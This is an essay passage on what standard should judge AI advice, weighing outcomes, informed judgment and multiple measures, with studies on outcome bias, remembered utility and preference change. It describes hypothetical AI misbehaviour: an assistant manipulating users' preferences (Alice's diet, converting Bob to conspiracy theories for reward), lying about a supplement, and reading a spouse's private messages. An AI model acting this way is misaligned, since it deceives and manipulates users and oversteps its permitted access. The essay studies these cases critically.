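On one view, outcomes are the standard that labels must meet. A preference label is a prediction that one answer will help more than another, and we judge predictions by what happens. Doctors had sensible reasons to prescribe the heart-rhythm drugs, and the deaths showed that they were wrong. A chatbot can also change a user's opinion of an answer much more easily than it can change his blood pressure. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply this view to suggestions of places to go. They define the benefit of an outing as

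$$U = V - C + \epsilon$$

where $V$ is the value of the activity to that person, $C$ is the cost of getting there in time and money, and $\epsilon$ covers whatever the model can't predict. A restaurant across town may deserve its high ratings and still leave a diner worse off than the café next door would have. Uğurel and Yabe use simulated travellers because nobody can observe the evening a real diner would otherwise have had.

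A second view makes the person's own informed judgment the standard, because it is her life. Outcomes count as evidence because an informed person would want to know about them. Medicine uses a version of this view for decision aids, materials that help patients choose between options. According to *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, the agreed criterion for a good choice is that it matches what the informed patient finds most important. A woman who understands a screening test and declines it may have chosen well even if she later gets the disease.

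The third view is that neither is the standard, so researchers must weigh several imperfect measures together. The best argument for it is that the measures fail in different circumstances. Flattery raises ratings without improving anyone's health, and a patient can recover by luck after bad advice. But a developer with several measures can emphasise whichever one favours the product. Choosing the weights before seeing the results helps, but someone still has to justify them.

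### Good advice and bad luck

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed how much luck affects people's judgments of a decision. In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man could have a heart operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician chose to operate. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same facts in both cases.

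The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no, but those seven had the bias too. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, using separate groups for good and bad outcomes. Good outcomes raised the ratings by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not count.

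In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students imagined a partner drawing cards for them both, with $20 each for a red card. The partner drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card but not after a red one, since a red card suggested that the unknown deck contained plenty of them. Yet students tended to trust the partner more after the worse decision. When the partner switched after a red card and won again, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the partner choose again and one became less willing. When the partner switched after a black card and lost again, three of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

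Follow-up ratings can have the same bias, and so can hindsight-simulated labels if the rater sees only one possible outcome.

Luck doesn't refute the first view, though, because its supporters can use the average result for many people who received the same answer. Baron and Hershey accept that people can learn the odds from a series of similar decisions, and that outcomes are fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If survivors of the heart operation live to 70 on average, 1,000 such men would live an average of 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it, so the operation would be good advice for all of them, including the 80 it would kill.

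### What people choose, feel and remember

Averaging outcomes over many people still requires choosing what to measure, and the obvious candidates conflict. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight of an outcome in a person's choices, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. The paper's example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between them. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him, but the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

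A preference label records a choice between answers, so it is closer to decision utility. A follow-up rating measures what Kahneman and colleagues call remembered utility, and memory distorts experience in a predictable way. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which made it less painful for most of them. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. People had judged each trial mainly by its worst moment and its end. Among colonoscopy patients, the average of the worst and last pain ratings correlated at 0.67 with how bad they later said the procedure had been, while its length correlated at only 0.03.

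Kahneman and colleagues suggest adding up the experience instead:

$$\text{total utility} = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

Here $u(t)$ is how the person feels at time $t$, and $v$ converts that feeling to a common scale on which neutral is zero. For the man with back pain, this would mean recording his pain and mood every day or so. If he rates an exercise programme only once, at the end, he could rate it highly because the final week was good, even if he was miserable for the five weeks before.

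Memory can matter in its own right, however. In a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half. That minute was uncomfortable but often milder than what came before, and these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether better memories would make patients more willing to return. If a patient returns and doctors catch a cancer early, that patient may be better off for the extra discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues say their method applies only where someone has already judged that feelings are the right thing to measure.

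### Which outcome each theory of well-being would choose

That prior judgment depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually divide the answers into three kinds, as Derek Parfit did in 1984. A researcher would measure something different for the man with back pain under each one.

| Theory | What is good for him | What to measure | Advice it could wrongly favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | Feeling good and not suffering | Pain and mood, many times over the period | A comforting lie |
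| Desire | Getting what he wants, usually if well informed | Progress towards goals he named beforehand | Help with a goal that will make him miserable |
| Objective list | Goods such as health, knowledge and friendship, whether or not he wants them | Mobility, understanding of his condition, time with friends | Help towards a life he doesn't want |

Money isn't in the table because all three theories treat it mostly as a means. The Kenyan business owners' profits are a good outcome measure only if the owners spend the money on something that benefits them.

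A developer doesn't have to decide which theory is right. The choice makes no practical difference when daily pain, progress towards the user's goals and mobility all favour the same answer. When they favour different answers, the developer needs to know, and averaging the three measures would hide the conflict. This is a good reason to prefer the third view, at least when the extra measures are easy to collect.

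### Different goals and lowered expectations

Two people with the same illness may reasonably want different things, such as a longer life or fewer weeks in hospital. A single outcome measure will then be wrong for one of them. Decision aids deal with this by giving patients the facts and, in some cases, an exercise for working out what matters most to them. *The Meaning of Screening* summarises a 2024 review of 209 trials, in which decision aids raised patients' knowledge by 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the accuracy of their beliefs about risk. *Clarifying Values* pools trials of the exercises and finds a smaller effect on choices, a reduction of about four percentage points in those that conflict with the patient's values. Still, the trials show that researchers can measure whether a choice suits the person who made it without assuming that everyone should choose the same thing.

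Supporters of the first view can build goals into the outcome, as Uğurel and Yabe do by giving each simulated traveller different preferences. But researchers have to learn real people's preferences from what those people say or choose. The person's judgment then helps define the standard, which is most of what supporters of the second view want.

Informed judgment is a less reliable guide to someone's interests when they have become used to bad conditions. Suppose a woman has cared for her father alone for ten years and no longer expects a free evening. She asks an assistant how to feel less tired. One answer helps her accept her situation, and another helps her apply for a carer who would take over two nights a week. Even if she knew all the facts, she might prefer the first answer and feel calmer after following it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) asks how an AI system should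 help someone whose preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. Counting her free evenings would show a loss that her ratings and mood scores could both miss.

Outsiders also make the opposite mistake and underrate other people's lives. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* that people underestimate how far they would adapt to changed circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. A rater who has never used a wheelchair may think life in one is much worse than it is, and so mark down an answer that helps a user live well in one. If the user reports a good life, the rater should believe her unless there is specific evidence that she has given up something she would want back.

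### When the advice changes what someone wants

An assistant can also change the preferences by which a user will later judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. The AI has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. She would have been horrified by this at the start, but a follow-up rating would reflect her changed preferences.

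Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the person's reward function, written $R_\theta$, change over time, with $\theta$ standing for the person's current beliefs, feelings and preferences. In a second example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects the first time, which costs the AI 100 points, but the content makes him a believer, and each further showing earns 100. After three showings the AI is 100 points ahead. The researchers compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count, including these four:

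| Whose preferences count | What the AI does to Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, because his first objection no longer counts |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a believer if he had started as one |
| Those of every version of Bob he could become | Leaves him alone, because the versions disagree |

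They liken ordinary training on human ratings to the second row, because the rater judges a response only after it has had its effect. The same reasoning applies to follow-up ratings. A user who rates a response six weeks later knows more about its consequences, but the assistant has also had that time to change what the user wants.

Relying on someone's starting preferences isn't safe either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it.

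The rule in the last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected utility as that version would judge it. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that no other improves on for some versions without being worse for others. The researchers admit that doing nothing may often be the only policy to pass. They also point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome. Bob's numbers could equally describe a pupil who hates mathematics until a tutor gets her interested in it.

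Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that the rule is too conservative, because influence on preferences is natural and no assistant can avoid it. They would let the AI pursue the user's well-being within limits on how it may change the user. One limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, such as short-term wants, practical goals and deeper values:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

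Here $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how far the layers disagree in situation $s_t$, $\gamma$ discounts later conflict, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. Another limit requires that the person, looking back, mostly endorses what happened.

This is more practical than a rule that nearly always favors inaction, but neither limit protects Bob, because a convinced conspiracy theorist can be free of inner conflict and grateful for his conversion. Kanwal and Tran also want beliefs to stay grounded in evidence and free of manipulation, and that requirement separates Bob from the pupil. The tutor can win her over while telling her the truth about mathematics. So when a user's goals have changed, it helps to check whether the claims that changed them were true, as well as whether the user is pleased.

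Some apparent changes are only noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to be simplifying their reasoning over time, while others just seemed inconsistent. A developer who sees a user's goals change between two surveys should first find out how often they would change without any advice.

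However, Kirk and colleagues found real changes in the four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots. Users of the warm versions came to see the AI relatively more as a friend than as a tool. Across all versions, people grew more attached to the chatbot while finding it less rewarding. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week on a 100-point scale, and their sense that the chatbot understood them fell by almost as much.

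### Honesty, privacy and other people

An assistant might tell the man with back pain that a worthless supplement has strong evidence behind it. He takes it and feels better because he expects to. The lie therefore scores well on his pain, his mood and his follow-up rating. A supporter of the first view can reply that lies damage trust in the long run, but he may never discover this one. The second view better explains what is wrong, because his judgment was not informed. *Impact of an informed choice invitation on uptake of screening for diabetes* defines an informed choice as one that draws on the best evidence, reflects the person's values, and involves neither deception nor coercion.

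Privacy and autonomy raise similar problems. A budgeting assistant might give a woman better advice after reading her husband's private messages without permission, and measuring her savings would capture only the benefit. An assistant that nags someone into a sensible pension may leave her richer but with less say over her own life. To check for such problems, researchers have to examine what the assistant did rather than what happened to the user. They can compare its claims with the facts, list the data it used, and see whether it accepted a refusal. It seems better to reject a version for serious failures of this kind than to weigh them against a few points of pain relief.

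Outcomes for the user also leave out effects on other people. A price cut that helps one shop may take customers from the shop next door. An unnecessary antibiotic may satisfy the patient, but it makes resistant infections slightly more likely for others. Some effects appear only across a whole population. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the group's work less varied. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that people with less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI system an incentive to make people's preferences more alike. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends Carroll and colleagues' question from a single user to populations whose values are changing.

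A user may knowingly accept a gain that harms someone else, so even her informed judgment isn't enough to account for effects on other people. For advice about disputes, prices or infectious disease, developers need to measure those effects separately, and sometimes to ask the people affected.

### When an expert and an outcome disagree

Since outcomes can mislead in so many ways, a developer shouldn't discard an informed-rater label as soon as an outcome contradicts it. Four checks, in this order, narrow down the cause:

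1. **Did people follow the advice?** If they didn't, the raters may have been right about the treatment but wrong about which answer would get people to try it.
2. **Could chance explain the result?** For one user, the answer is nearly always yes. Even the Penda trial, with thousands of patients, couldn't rule out chance.
3. **Does the outcome matter to this user?** The best evidence is what the user wanted before the conversation, since the advice may have changed it.
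4. **Was the label wrong?** If the disagreement survives the first three checks, it probably was.

A developer who applies these checks only when an outcome contradicts the experts will keep finding reasons to excuse the experts. The developer should therefore also apply them to a sample of cases in which label and outcome agree, and should decide beforehand what would count as failing each check.

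Suppose physiotherapists compare two answers for people with long-lasting back pain, and prefer the one that sets out an exercise programme to the one that recommends a daily walk. The developer asks 2,000 people what they most want, then gives each answer to a random half of them. Among the first 200 to reach twelve weeks, average pain on a ten-point scale is 4.4 with the exercise answer and 4.0 with the walking answer, the opposite of what we would expect from the physiotherapists' label.

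About half of each group did most of what their answer recommended, so the difference in pain probably isn't due to one group following its advice more closely. It may be due to chance. With 100 people in each group and typical variation in pain (a standard deviation of 2.5 points), the true difference could be anywhere from 0.3 points in favour of exercise to 1.1 in favour of walking. The developer waits for results from the other 1,800 people. The difference is still 0.4 points, but the interval now runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in favour of walking.

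The developer then looks at what people had said they wanted. 1,200 of them wanted less pain, and in this group the walking answer is again better by 0.4 points (0.1 to 0.7). The other 800 mainly wanted to get back to something they had given up, such as gardening or a job that involves lifting. In this second group, 55% of people with the exercise answer had returned to it, compared with 45% of people with the walking answer, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. The physiotherapists' label was therefore right for this group, and pain was the wrong outcome to check it against.

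For the 1,200 users who wanted less pain, the label was wrong, at least at twelve weeks. The physiotherapists may have been thinking of patients they supervise in person, or cared more about strength than about pain. The developer can show them each user's goal, ask them to rate the answers again, and test the new labels on people who weren't in the trial. If the physiotherapists still prefer the exercise answer for people who mainly want less pain, the developer should give that group the walking answer unless a longer follow-up reverses the result.
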